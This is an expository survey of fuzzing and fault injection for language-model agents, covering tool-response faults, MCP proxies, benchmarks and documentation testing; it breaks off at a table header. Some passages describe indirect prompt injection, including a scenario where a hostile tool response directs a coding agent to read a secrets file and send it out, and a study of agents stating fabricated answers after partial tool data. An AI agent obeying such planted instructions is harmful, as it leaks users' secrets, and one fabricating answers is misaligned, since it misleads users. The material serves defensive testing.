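# Fuzzing the tool and API responses that language-model agents consume

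## How fuzzing works and why code coverage says little about an agent

Fuzzing tests software with a program, called a fuzzer, that runs it on many automatically generated or altered inputs and watches for failures. Developers have long used it on compilers, file viewers and network services. Researchers now also apply it to language-model agents, in which a language model works through a task by calling tools such as a web search, a database or a file editor. They mostly alter the tool response, which is everything a tool sends back after a call, and the tool documentation, from which the model learns what each tool does and how to call it. An agent that books travel, for example, acts on the prices and dates that a booking service returns. If those are wrong, late or supplied by an attacker, the agent can book the wrong flight even though every program involved runs without a fault.

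### The fuzzing loop

The method takes its name from fuzz, a generator of random characters that Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989), in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, ran against 88 UNIX programs, making more than 24% of them crash or hang. Many later fuzzers use the result of one run to decide on the next. Manès, Han and colleagues (2018), in *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing*, describe a general loop that fits most designs. In simplified form it goes like this:

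1. Choose a seed. The fuzzer picks an input from a pool, usually a well-formed one such as a valid image file.
2. Mutate it. A mutation operator, for instance a rule that flips a bit or replaces a number, turns the seed into a new input.
3. Execute. The fuzzer runs the system on the new input.
4. Observe. An oracle, the rule that decides whether a run counts as a failure, checks for a crash or some other violation. The fuzzer also records whatever else it measures about the run.
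5. Keep or discard. If the measurements mark the input as promising, it joins the pool and can serve as a seed. The loop then starts again, until time or money runs out.

A fuzzer uses a feedback signal to select which inputs to keep. This signal is separate from the oracle, because an input can be worth keeping even if it causes no failure. The best-known signal is the one AFL uses. Zalewski, who wrote the tool, explains in *american fuzzy lop* that AFL keeps a mutated file when the file makes the program move between pieces of code in a way that no earlier file did. AFL's search is thus guided by code coverage, the share of a program's statements or branches that a set of tests has executed.

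Suppose, for example, that a program rejects every file that doesn't start with a certain four-byte signature, and checks the bytes one at a time. Blind guessing needs about 4.3 billion (256⁴) tries on average. A fuzzer that keeps each file that passes one more check needs about 256 tries per byte, or roughly a thousand in all, provided it alters the right byte each time. This works only if the program executes different code as the input gets closer to the signature.

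Manès and colleagues classify fuzzers by how much of the system they observe. A black-box fuzzer uses only the program's inputs and outputs. A white-box fuzzer analyses the program's internals, typically by working out which conditions an input must satisfy to reach a given branch and then solving for such an input. This is systematic but slow. Grey-box fuzzers, such as AFL, collect only partial information that is quick to gather from each run, which leaves time to test more inputs.

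The source of the inputs is a separate choice. Mutation-based fuzzing starts from seeds, as in the loop above. Grammar-based fuzzing generates inputs from a formal description of their structure, so they are valid by construction. Writing the description takes work, but *Building Fast Fuzzers* (2019) points out that mutating inputs without using the format often produces ones that fail validation in trivial ways. Generating valid XML, for example, is a better way to reach the application behind an XML parser.

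The difference matters for tool responses, many of which are structured data. If a response contains a price of 120 and the currency EUR, a random byte change may delete a quotation mark, so the whole response fails to parse. A generator that preserves the structure can return a price of minus 5, or 120 in a currency that wasn't requested. Either response parses, so the agent has to decide what to do with it.

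### One turn of an agent

An agent is itself a loop, and most of it is ordinary code. This code, the harness, parses the model's output and runs the tools. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes one turn. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model responds with a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. The harness runs the tool, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which either requests another tool or finishes. The model never runs anything itself, and it receives the tool's description and result but not its code.

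Many agents find and call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between agents and the servers that offer tools. Each tool has a name, a description and a schema for its parameters. It may also have an output schema, which defines the format of a valid result and which a fuzzer can use as a grammar.

A tester can alter anything that enters the model along this route. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025) builds attack tools by editing harmless tools and their documentation. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) simulates everyday failures instead. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) studies indirect prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in content the agent retrieves and the agent follows them as if they came from the user.

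| What a tester alters | When it takes effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool documentation | Before the first call | Add "_v1" to a tool's name, praise the tool in its own description, or add a parameter (*MCP Security Bench (MSB)*) |
| Returned data | After a call | Substitute a word, or turn text into a number (Iannillo and colleagues) |
| File, page or e-mail contents | After a call that retrieves them | Plant an instruction in an e-mail or web page (Zhang and colleagues) |
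| Error messages | In place of a result | Return an error without contacting the tool (Iannillo and colleagues) |
| Timing | Between call and result | Wait 30 seconds, or never answer (Iannillo and colleagues) |

An alteration does not always reach the model, because the harness processes tool responses first. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that the harness show the model errors that arise while a tool runs, such as a failed API call or a date in the wrong format, so that the model can correct its call. The harness is free to withhold errors in the request itself. The specification also recommends checking structured results against the output schema, so a harness that follows this advice may block a result in which a word has replaced a price. A delay changes no text, so it affects the model's next decision only once the harness stops waiting and reports a timeout. A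 tester who sees no change in behaviour therefore has to find out whether the model coped with the alteration or never received it.

### The proxy

A tester can change a response by rewriting the tool or the agent, but it is usually easier to put a proxy between them. A proxy is a program that passes messages along and edits some of them. Before language-model agents existed, Miller and colleagues mentioned a similar module, which sits in a network data stream and destroys or modifies packets at random.

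MCP-Injector, a proxy that Iannillo and colleagues built, acts as a tool server to the agent and as a client to the real server, so neither has to change. For each call, it reads the tool's name and arguments and uses a seeded random sequence to pick an alteration or none. It then forwards the call, applies any alteration to the real response, and writes a log entry. It can also produce errors and endless waits without contacting the tool.

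Iannillo and colleagues checked whether the proxy itself affected the agent by running the same tasks without a proxy and with one that changed nothing. None of the 18 statistical comparisons showed a significant difference. A small effect is still possible, but it would be far smaller than that of the injected faults, which lowered the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10.

The proxy in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) answers from saved snapshots, because live websites change from day to day and those changes would mix with the tester's own. A seed number fully determines the alterations it applies. The interceptors in *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) also intercept the agent's calls to its model and to other agents. They write every fault they inject to a separate record, so that testers can later check a diagnosis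 against it.

A proxy in the same position can also alter tool documentation, since the list of tools comes from the server too, although MCP-Injector leaves that list unchanged. A proxy cannot alter traffic that bypasses it. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers and normally passes their output to the model before the developer's application receives anything. To test how an agent handles those results, a tester would have to alter the web page itself.

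### Why branch coverage loses its meaning

With a proxy in place, a tester could in principle copy AFL by instrumenting the harness and the tools and keeping every altered response that makes them execute a new branch. Zhang and colleagues explain why this would guide the search badly. In a conventional program, each branch represents a distinct behaviour, so an input that reaches a new branch makes the program do something new and is worth mutating further. An agent's behaviour comes from the neural network, and the code around the network can run in much the same way whatever the network outputs. For example, they argue that Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, executes the same code when it runs its file-reading tool as when it runs its file-writing tool, although the two actions are completely different.

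Code coverage can fail to distinguish harmful from harmless uses of the same tool. In a scenario from Zhang and colleagues, a user asks Gemini CLI to fix a bug and then scan the result with a third-party security tool. An attacker controls that tool and uses its response to instruct the agent to read a file of secrets and send the contents to a web address. The agent can execute the same statements of the same function whether it reads source code for the user or secrets for the attacker. Only the file name differs, and branch coverage does not record file names. If an altered response got the agent to open the secret file but not send it, that would be partial progress, like matching the first two bytes of the signature. A fuzzer guided by branches would still discard that response.

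Coverage can also rise without any new decision by the model. A garbled response can trigger an exception, a retry and a log message, each of which runs new branches, before the model decides anything new. *FLARE* (2026), a fuzzer for systems of several cooperating agents, offers some support for this. The branches its tests left uncovered were mainly redundant error-handling blocks and code for rare cases such as odd symbols or extreme numbers. Covering them would not obviously teach a tester anything about the agents' choices. *FLARE* also lists 15 failures in which agents deviated from their instructions, and none of this kind for two general-purpose Python fuzzers, Frelatage and PythonFuzz. However, the fuzzers differ in more than their feedback signal, so the result cannot be attributed to coverage alone.

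Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) reach the same view in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, starting from ordinary software testing. They write that statement and branch coverage do not capture which tools an agent selects or how a task unfolds over many steps, and that no widely accepted standard exists for when an agent's tests are sufficient. This support is not independent, since Roychoudhury also co-wrote *VeriGrey*, and it does not rest on a measurement. The argument against branch coverage is good but still lacks a direct experiment. Zhang and colleagues compare their fuzzer, which uses the sequence of tool calls as feedback, with black-box testing and not with a fuzzer guided by branch coverage.

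This argument also applies only to the agent's decisions. Coverage keeps its usual meaning for the code of the tools themselves, which *ToFu* (2026) fuzzes. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) applies coverage to the parts of the harness that depend on the model's output.

### Rejected inputs, chance and cost

Replacing the feedback signal would not be enough to make a conventional fuzzer work on an agent. Random bytes, which crashed many UNIX programs, rarely make a language model do anything in particular. Zhang and colleagues expect a model to reject or ignore text scrambled by conventional mutation, and even fluent text can fail. When they gave Gemini CLI a plainly worded injection labeled as important, the agent flagged it as suspicious and continued its task. This problem affects planted instructions more than data, because a response with a random digit in a price is still readable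 and does not look suspicious.

Agents are also harder to fuzz because their behaviour varies by chance. AFL relies on the same file nearly always taking the same path through the program. Huo and colleagues note that an agent may pass a test in one run and fail it in the next with nothing changed. This makes the keep-or-discard step less reliable, because chance rather than the mutation may have caused a new behaviour. It also makes failures easier to miss: if an altered response misleads the agent one time in five, a single run has an 80% chance of missing the failure, and a tester needs 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

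Zhan and colleagues reduce the variation by setting the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks each next word, to zero. Iannillo and colleagues fix their injector's random seed, but the faults still depend on which calls the agent makes, and the team reports that complete runs are not exactly repeatable.

A conventional fuzzer could easily run each input fourteen times, because it can execute a small program thousands of times a second. For most programs, just the inputs worth keeping number between 1,000 and 10,000, according to Google's *technical details* of AFL. Each run of an agent, however, involves several calls to a language model. Iannillo and colleagues needed about 58 hours for 1,350 runs on their own machines, about two and a half minutes per run. At that rate, a million runs would take nearly five years. Hosted models may answer faster, but each call costs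 money.

Fuzzing campaigns are therefore small. Zhang and colleagues allow at most 100 runs of the agent per user task. Their fuzzer has to achieve 8.7 different attack goals on average in those runs, which leaves about eleven runs per goal. If every input were repeated 14 times, 100 runs would cover only seven inputs. Each run may also reveal little. *AGENTVIGIL* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025), which applies the fuzzing loop to content that agents retrieve, points out that an outside tester learns only whether the attack succeeded, a signal so sparse that the search may become little better than random.

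With a budget like this, a fuzzer has to choose its inputs well and learn as much as possible from each run. Researchers disagree about what to mutate. Some reproduce the faults of real tools, others rewrite the documentation, and others write text meant to redirect the agent. They also disagree about what to measure in place of code coverage. Proposals include whether an attack succeeds, the order of the agent's tool calls, and the activity of neurons inside the model.

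## The case for injecting the faults that real tools produce

Even without an attacker, services time out, servers refuse requests, and software updates change response formats. Some testers therefore base their mutations on these everyday faults and apply them roughly in proportion to how often each occurs. This is a form of fault injection, which means introducing a chosen fault at an interface and observing the effect.

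A deployed agent will eventually meet the faults that real tools produce, so its developers need to know how it copes with them. Waiting for these faults to occur is a poor way to find out, because many are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to reproduce on a live system, as *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) points out for messages between agents. A tester who knows how common each fault is can instead draw faults at random from that distribution. The agent's behaviour then doesn't affect which fault comes next, so the fuzzing loop still needs an oracle but doesn't need a feedback signal or a keep-or-discard step.

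In AWS's guidance on agents, *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* recommends running such experiments at least monthly. Testers should write down beforehand which fallback should take over, how much worse the results may get and how long recovery may take.

Iannillo and colleagues have worked out the approach in the most detail. They wanted the mix of faults to follow reported incidents instead of a tester's guesses.

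### How MCP-Injector chooses a fault

The MCP-Injector proxy works in four steps, called observe, decide, act and record. In the decide step, it selects the type and duration of the fault.

A fault's persistence schedule determines how long it lasts. A transient fault affects one call, an intermittent fault comes and goes over several calls, and a permanent fault recurs on every later call. An agent can get past a transient fault by retrying, but retrying after a permanent fault only wastes time, so the agent has to find another tool or tell the user that it cannot finish.

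To learn how often each combination of fault and schedule occurs, Iannillo and colleagues studied bug reports ("issues") and proposed code changes ("pull requests") on GitHub. In September 2025 they collected 1,774 public repositories of MCP tool servers and took up to 200 recent issues and pull requests from each. After removing duplicates, build problems and threads in languages other than English, they had 57,240 discussion threads. GPT-4o then assigned each thread a failure type and a persistence, at a cost of about $800. As a check, two researchers labelled 117 threads by hand and a third settled their disagreements. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.93 for failure type and 0.80 for persistence.

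Most of the threads, 42,411 in all, described no failure. Another 1,005 left the type of failure or its persistence unclear. The remaining 13,824 reports supply the weights for MCP-Injector's six mutation operators:

| Operator | Effect on the tool response | Permanent | Intermittent | Transient | Share of draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | An error message replaces the result | 9,075 | 669 | 97 | 71.2% |
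| Incorrect output | Random values replace about a third of the words | 1,733 | 155 | 1 | 13.7% |
| Silent drop | No response ever arrives | 963 | 167 | 4 | 8.2% |
| Invalid output | The result has the wrong data type | 511 | 47 | 1 | 4.0% |
| Delayed response | The result arrives 30 seconds late | 157 | 51 | 1 | 1.5% |
| Minor mistake | A character changes in about 8% of the words | 177 | 15 | 0 | 1.4% |

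The proxy weights each combination by its share of the 13,824 usable reports. Permanent explicit errors account for 9,075 of them, so the proxy picks that combination in 65.6% of draws. Permanent faults of all kinds make up 91.3% of draws, and transient faults only 0.75%.

These weights reflect the faults people report on GitHub, which differ from the faults agents encounter. People rarely file a bug report about a timeout that disappears on the second try, but they do report a tool that never works. Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge this and call their mix a stress profile. They add that its shape agrees with a study of 520 software faults from space missions, but 61.4% of those faults were steadily reproducible, far below the 91.3% in their mix.

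The reports determine only how often the proxy picks each fault. The researchers chose how severe each fault is, including the length of the delay and the share of words to change. For example, they set the delay at 30 seconds because the connection times out after 60.

The intermittent schedule is the weakest part of the calibration. Iannillo and colleagues wanted the share of calls that an intermittent fault spoils to match the share of recurring faults that the reports describe as intermittent, which for explicit errors is 669 / (669 + 9,075), or 6.9%. But the share of bugs that are intermittent does not show how often an intermittent bug strikes while it lasts. The released software also departs from the formula. It keeps an intermittent error active for about 4.3 calls on average and triggers it on each call with a probability of 2.2%, so most of these errors expire without ever striking.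 As a result, intermittent and transient faults together made up only 9 of the 1,905 faults in the experiment, which in effect tested permanent faults.

### What the faults did to the agents

The experiment ran every combination of 25 tasks, three random seeds, three agent frameworks, two models and three conditions (no proxy, an idle proxy and a proxy that injected faults), or 1,350 runs in total. The models were OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B. Another language model graded the answers.

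The faults cut the average task score by 60%, even though the proxy injected no fault in about one in eight of its runs. Crashes and timeouts, which score zero, account for little of the drop. Among tasks that the agents completed both with and without faults, the average score fell by 57%.

A low score does not always mean that the agent misbehaved. Every fault applied to all of a task's tools, so an agent that got a permanent error on its first call got only errors after that. The best it could do was report the failure. In one task, the agent explained that it could not query a map service and offered to try something else, and the grader gave it zero on every measure. In another, the agent's tools failed, it answered a question about AI conferences from memory, and it scored 9.4. A real bug might disable one tool and leave the others working, which an agent could work around more easily.

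The records of what agents did after a fault are more informative. The next call went to a different tool in 57% of cases and to the same tool in 21%, and in the remaining 22% the agent stopped calling tools and wrote its answer. Iannillo and colleagues also read samples of the larger model's reasoning and found no case in which it distinguished a permanent error from a temporary one. It typically attributed the error to its own parameters and retried with a small change, in one run twelve times in a row.

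The larger model completed 91.1% of its runs under faults and the smaller one 95.6%. Iannillo and colleagues conclude that scale does not improve fault tolerance, but their data are too limited to establish this. The difference of 4.4 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from −0.2 to 9.3, and about half of it was present without faults. They also compared what fraction of its fault-free score each model kept under faults. The estimated difference was close to zero, with an interval from −0.39 to 0.37, so either model could have a sizeable advantage.

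The choice of framework may matter more. Agents built with LangChain, a widely used toolkit, lost about 0.9 fewer points than agents that followed a plan-and-execute design, a difference that is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). The plan-and-execute agents made more tool calls and so encountered 8.6 faults per run, compared with 2.3 for LangChain.

### Other catalogues of faults

Other teams have compiled their own lists, and the lists differ more than you would expect if real tools had a single, well-known distribution of faults.

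*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) injects eight kinds of fault. Four affect the connection: timeouts, resets, and temporary or permanent rate limits. The others are partial responses, changed formats, outdated data and empty results. A preset determines how many calls fail. Gupta ran 1,280 trials with Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o on simulated jobs such as booking a flight. A program checked the final state of each trial, for instance whether the right passenger had a confirmed reservation. With faults on 15–20% of calls, reliability fell by 7.5% for ReAct, a simple design that alternates reasoning and tool calls, and by 10% for Reflexion, which adds a step where the model reflects on its failures.

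The benchmark's most prominent figure, a drop in success from 96.9% to 88.1%, comes from rewording the user's request, not from tool faults. Gupta also reports that rate limits did the most harm, with a success rate 2.5 percentage points below that of a mixture of faults. Each type of fault had only 80 runs, so this is a difference of two runs.

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) bases its noise categories on logs of interactions between users and agents. Its five kinds of tool noise are failed calls, incomplete responses, wrong facts, misleading content and irrelevant padding. Across 24 models and model settings, noise from tools and users lowered accuracy by 20.8% on average, and tool noise lowered it more than muddled user instructions did.

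*AgentNoiseBench* uses realistic categories of noise, but not realistic severity. A language model writes the noise. Before the test, the researchers repeatedly revised that model's prompt so that its noise would hurt a reference agent, such as one running OpenAI's o3, as much as possible while leaving each task solvable. This was a feedback-driven search, though they ran it only once and then used the frozen prompt against every agent. The 20.8% therefore reflects noise selected for harm, and ordinary noise may do less.

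*AgentChaos* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) alters the model's replies on their way to the harness and leaves the tool responses unchanged. For example, it can cut short the model's request for a tool. It applies six faults (errors, timeouts, and empty, truncated, garbled or wrongly formatted replies) to either the text or the tool call. Each fault follows one of four schedules: once, always, on 30% of calls, or on the first three calls only. That makes 48 combinations, and 17 special cases bring the total to 65.

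They measured how many fewer problems each agent system solved on its first attempt. On a set of programming problems, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model, the loss was 48.6 percentage points for MapCoder, in which planning, coding and debugging agents work in sequence, and 18.5 points for EvoMAC, whose agents revise their work repeatedly. In the project's own figures, MapCoder comes last with all four models, but the order of the other systems changes. EvoMAC loses the least of the four systems with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the second most with GPT-5.2. This contradicts the project's website, which concludes that architecture and not the model determines robustness because the ranking is the same for all four models.

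In *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026) describe a way to inject faults into tool calls, model calls and messages between agents. When they delayed one model call by one second in ChatDev, a team of cooperating coding agents, the whole run took 48 seconds longer on average, with a median of 14 seconds. The delay doesn't change any text, so ordinary variation between runs may explain much of the increase.

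A more serious gap is that these injected faults don't include actions that succeed but appear to fail. When MCP-Injector or *ReliabilityBench* injects an error, or MCP-Injector silently drops a call, the tool has not carried out the action. A real booking service may make the booking and then lose the connection before confirming it. The customer then pays twice if the agent retries, or is wrongly told that the booking failed if the agent gives up.

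*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) studies this situation. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.) Xu recorded 96 model responses and replayed them through several versions of a harness while injecting ten kinds of fault, including a crash after the tool has acted but before the harness has logged the action. The study ran 7,513 trials on Windows and as many on Linux. Among 200 trials with such a crash or a repeated request, each of three simple harnesses carried out the action more than once in 117. The full version, which gives each action a fixed identifier that the tool checks before acting, never did.

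Xu switched off the step in which the harness queries the tool after a crash to find out what happened. The harness still repeated no actions, but in all 100 crashes it could not determine whether the action had taken place. The full set of safeguards cut the number of operations per second to about a seventh. Because the model's responses were recordings, these results concern only the harness and do not show how a model would deal with an uncertain outcome.

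### Results on newer models

Most of these studies use models that are now old or small, so their failure rates may be out of date. The strongest model tested in *AgentNoiseBench*, GPT-5.2, still dropped from 81% to 61% under tool noise on simulated customer-service tasks.

In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. These models are more recent, although their makers have since released stronger ones. The benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools. A fixed rule selects which tool on the solution path will fail, and every model receives the same faulty response. The fault is either explicit, such as a "not found" error, or implicit, with the right format but wrong content. It is also either transient or permanent. If a permanent fault makes the task impossible to finish, an agent passes by stopping gracefully, so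 ToolMaze avoids one of the problems with MCP-Injector's scores.

| Model and prompt | No fault | Explicit, transient | Explicit, permanent | Implicit, transient | Implicit, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 49.0% | 27.0% | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with warning | 76.3% | 75.5% | 39.5% | 27.8% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 59.8% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
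| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with warning | 68.8% | 65.3% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 34.0% |

The table shows the share of tasks that each model completed with an ordinary prompt and with one that warns of possible tool failures. GPT-5.5 behaved similarly, averaging 31.2% across the four kinds of fault without the warning and 43.6% with it. With the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost almost nothing to transient errors, which a retry can fix. Newer models thus remain vulnerable to ordinary faults, partly because they fail to check for them.

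Zhu and colleagues also found that larger models recover better from faults, though this ability improves 3.66 times more slowly with size than basic task performance does. Their study compares more models, so it is better evidence on scale than the two gpt-oss models, and it suggests that size helps a little.

In *ToolMaze*, wrong content did far more damage than visible errors. *AgentCheck* (2026) had similar results when it injected twelve kinds of fault over MCP. On average, its five agents passed about nine in ten tests where a tool failed to run properly, but fewer than five in ten where the data were poor. In *AgentNoiseBench*, however, failed calls did the most harm.

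Part of this disagreement may come from the oracle. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, counted false answers separately from admissions of failure in 2,100 runs. When the operating system denied access to a file, agents found the right answer in 6.6% of runs and admitted failure or gave no result in 78.1%. When a tool returned only part of the data, they were right in 39.5% of runs and stated a false answer as fact in 38.3%. Denied access is therefore the worse fault if a tester counts unfinished tasks, but partial data is worse if the tester counts false answers.

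### What a fixed catalogue misses

The main objection to this approach is that a fixed catalogue can only reveal failures that someone has already imagined. Starting from real incidents helps less than it might seem, because Iannillo and colleagues defined their six failure types before sorting the reports into them. The 57,240 threads could not add new types and could only change how often the proxy uses each existing one.

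They acknowledge that their operators leave out changed schemas, truncated responses and missing parts of results. The last two omissions matter because partial data produced false answers more than twice as often as any of the eight other faults that Kaynar and colleagues tested. In one case a tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of 32,000 when the true figure was 48,750. The catalogue also has only one operator for explicit errors, although the way an error reaches the agent can change how the agent recovers. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) studies this effect.

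Even a complete list of faults would not settle when in a task to inject each one. For most models in *AgentNoiseBench*, noise reduced performance most when it came in the middle of a task. Wang, Chen and colleagues suggest that by then an agent acts more decisively on the information it has gathered. MCP-Injector rarely tests an agent that begins with good data and receives bad data halfway through. It draws its first fault at the first tool call, and more than nine in ten draws are permanent, so most runs are faulty from the start.

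Testers of conventional software have found bugs by searching for the right place to inject a fault. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites Legolas, a tool that chooses that place using the inferred state of a distributed system. It exposed 20 previously unknown bugs in six mature systems. That result does not establish whether a similar search would be worthwhile with agents, where each run is slow and its outcome partly random.

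Another remedy is to have a language model invent the faults. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) compares this method with fixed rules on OpenStack, a platform for running cloud services. The models' faults caused an observable failure in 44 of 79 runs, and the rule-based faults did so in 21 of 43, a similar share. On the same functions, the models' faults caused more visible crashes and more failures of particular workflows, while the rule-based faults revealed more silent data corruption, which agents appear to handle worst. OpenStack is not an agent, but the comparison suggests that invented faults should supplement a catalogue rather than replace it.

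### What the failure rate means

In defence of the catalogue, a search for failures cannot tell developers how often those failures will happen. If a fuzzer tries thousands of variants and finds fifty that mislead an agent, the number fifty reflects how long and how cleverly it searched. If the faults instead match those in deployment, the share of failed runs is an estimate of something the developers care about. In symbols:

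P(failure) = P(fault) × Σ wᵢ × P(failure | fault i)

Here P(fault) is the probability that a run includes a fault, wᵢ is the share of faults of type i, and the last term is the agent's failure rate in runs with a fault of that type. For simplicity, the formula assumes at most one fault per run and counts only failures that follow a fault.

The weights can change the result considerably. Kaynar and colleagues measured false-answer rates of 15.3% for denied permissions and 38.3% for partial results. If nine-tenths of a service's faults are denied permissions and one-tenth are partial results, an agent that meets a fault will give a false answer in 0.9 × 15.3% + 0.1 × 38.3% = 17.6% of cases. If the proportions are reversed, the figure is 36.0%.

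MCP-Injector supplies only part of this calculation. It measures how agents fail under each fault, and its weights estimate wᵢ with a bias towards lasting bugs. It does not estimate P(fault), because bug reports do not record how many calls succeeded. Iannillo and colleagues state that their weights are not operational failure rates. An agent whose score drops 60% under faults could therefore still work almost all the time if its tools rarely fail.

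A tester can also get a meaningful rate without drawing faults in their real proportions, by testing each type often enough to know its failure rate and applying the weights afterwards. This makes better use of a small budget. If each of 450 runs drew one fault with MCP-Injector's weights, about 295 would test a permanent explicit error and only about six would test a minor mistake. Developers who log their own tools' failures could then replace the weights from GitHub with weights from their logs, and use the same logs to calculate P(fault).

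## The case for testing tool documentation

MCP-Injector intervenes only after the agent has called a tool. The agent knows the tool only through its documentation and may already have made a mistake by then. If the description omits something, or describes what the tool can do too narrowly or incorrectly, the agent can fail even when every server is working normally. Some researchers therefore look for failures in the documentation first.

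Faulty tool descriptions are common. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to compare the descriptions of 19,200 MCP tools with their code and found a mismatch in 9.93% of them, most often because the description included something the code doesn't do. Some developers may mislead on purpose, but a mismatch also arises when a developer changes the code and forgets to update the description.

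### Three kinds of documentation error

Milev, Balunović and colleagues (2025), in *ToolFuzz*, distinguish documentation that is under-specified, over-specified or ill-specified.

Under-specified documentation leaves out information the agent needs. The documentation for LangChain's PubMed tool, which searches a database of medical papers, describes the input as "a search query" but doesn't explain how to search by date. When a user wanted papers from 2020 on cancer and RNA technology, the agent added "2020" to its search words, and the tool returned a paper from September 2024.

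Over-specified documentation describes a tool too narrowly. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) deliberately changed the description of a file-reading tool so that it listed only certain file types as readable. An agent that relies on this description will not try the tool on other files, although it would work.

Ill-specified documentation misdescribes what the tool does. Shi and colleagues give the example of a tool documented as searching both local and cloud files, when its code searches only local ones. If the search finds nothing, the agent may tell the user that the file doesn't exist in either place.

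### Rewriting before testing

In 2024, researchers mostly tried to improve documentation without testing it first. In *EASYTOOL*, Yuan, Song and colleagues (2024) wrote that tool documentation varied in format, contained a lot of useless detail and lacked examples. They had ChatGPT condense it into short descriptions with sample calls. On ToolBench, a large collection of web services, this cut the average length from 2,530 tokens (pieces of words) to 748. A GPT-4 agent's success rate on requests rose from 46% to 70%.

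A condensed description still can't include a rule that the original never mentioned. *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026) criticises EasyTool for not executing the tools. Yuan and colleagues did run them, but only to check the parameters in EasyTool's examples. DRAFT, another system from 2024, tries out a tool, rewrites its documentation based on the results, and repeats this until further changes would be redundant, according to *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025). *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (2026) gives the rewriting model sample requests and the errors they caused, and asks it to explain when not to use the tool.

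Rewriting a tool's description can help even if no one learns what was wrong with the original. A developer has to test the description to find out whether it misleads agents, and on which requests.

### How ToolFuzz searches for errors

ToolFuzz tests tool documentation by varying the user's requests while leaving the documentation unchanged. It looks for requests that crash a tool or lead to a wrong answer.

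One of the tools that Milev and colleagues use as an example searches a map. It takes a single text query, and its documentation says that it can find places by name or through simple queries such as "libraries in San Francisco". To find crashes, ToolFuzz works backwards from the tool to the user:

1. A fuzzer calls the tool directly with many different arguments and keeps those that cause an error. It draws realistic values from Faker, a library that generates made-up names, addresses and similar data.
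2. A language model checks each of these arguments against the documentation. In practice, a prompt orders the agent to call the tool with exactly that argument. If the documentation clearly rules the argument out, the model should refuse or correct it, and there is no gap to report.
3. A second prompt asks the model to imagine that it is a user and to write a natural request that would lead to this argument.
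4. The agent receives the request. If it calls the tool and the tool crashes, ToolFuzz records an error.

Suppose the map tool crashed on any query containing a postcode. The documentation doesn't exclude postcodes, so the argument would pass the second step. The third step might turn it into the question "Which libraries are there in 94103?", which a real user could easily ask.

Working in this order saves money because the fuzzer can call the tool many times without a language model, and the tester runs the agent only for arguments already known to cause problems. The agent is still needed because the fuzzer produces only arguments, and the tester must also find out whether an ordinary request would lead an agent to use them.

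Wrong answers are harder to detect because they don't raise an error. ToolFuzz relies on the idea that requests with the same meaning should get the same result. A model writes a template with blanks, in this case for a type of place and a city, and fills them with synonyms. It might use "libraries", "public libraries" or "city libraries" for the first blank, and "SF", "San Francisco" or "San Francisco CA" for the second. ToolFuzz runs the agent on each version and applies three checks:

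1. Did the agent call the tool with identical arguments each time?
2. Did the tool return identical output each time?
3. Did the agent give the expected answer? To find out, a language model answers the same requests itself, and a majority vote determines the expected answer. The model then rates how well the agent's answers match it on a scale from 1 to 10, with 5 as the threshold.

ToolFuzz reports an error only if all three checks fail. With the map tool, the first check prevents few false alarms, because "City libraries in SF" and "public libraries in San Francisco" are different strings and fail it even if both searches work. The lists of results may also differ in harmless ways, and then only the third check can prevent a false alarm.

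Requiring all three checks to fail also makes ToolFuzz miss consistent mistakes. If the agent makes the same mistake with every wording, its arguments and the tool's output stay the same, so the first two checks pass and ToolFuzz reports nothing. Milev and colleagues added the third check partly to catch such mistakes, but it can't do so while the other two must also fail.

The method works better on a second map tool, which Milev and colleagues wrote to measure driving distances. They asked the agent for the distance from Paris to Lyon in five different wordings. The agent passed three different pairs of place names to the tool, such as "Paris" and "Lyon" or "Paris, France" and "Lyon, France". The tool returned about 465 km, the expected answer, for some wordings and 939 km for others. The researchers traced the error to city names without a country. Once the tool's description required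 a country, all five wordings passed.

### What ToolFuzz found

Milev and colleagues tested 32 LangChain tools that don't need an access key and 35 tools of their own, 33 of which they built for the crash tests. The agents used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. For comparison, they also tried two simpler methods, in which they asked GPT-4o to write requests that would cause errors. They gave it the tool's documentation in one method, and both the documentation and the source code in the other.

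| Method | Requests tried for crashes | Distinct crashes | Requests tried for wrong answers | Confirmed wrong answers | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
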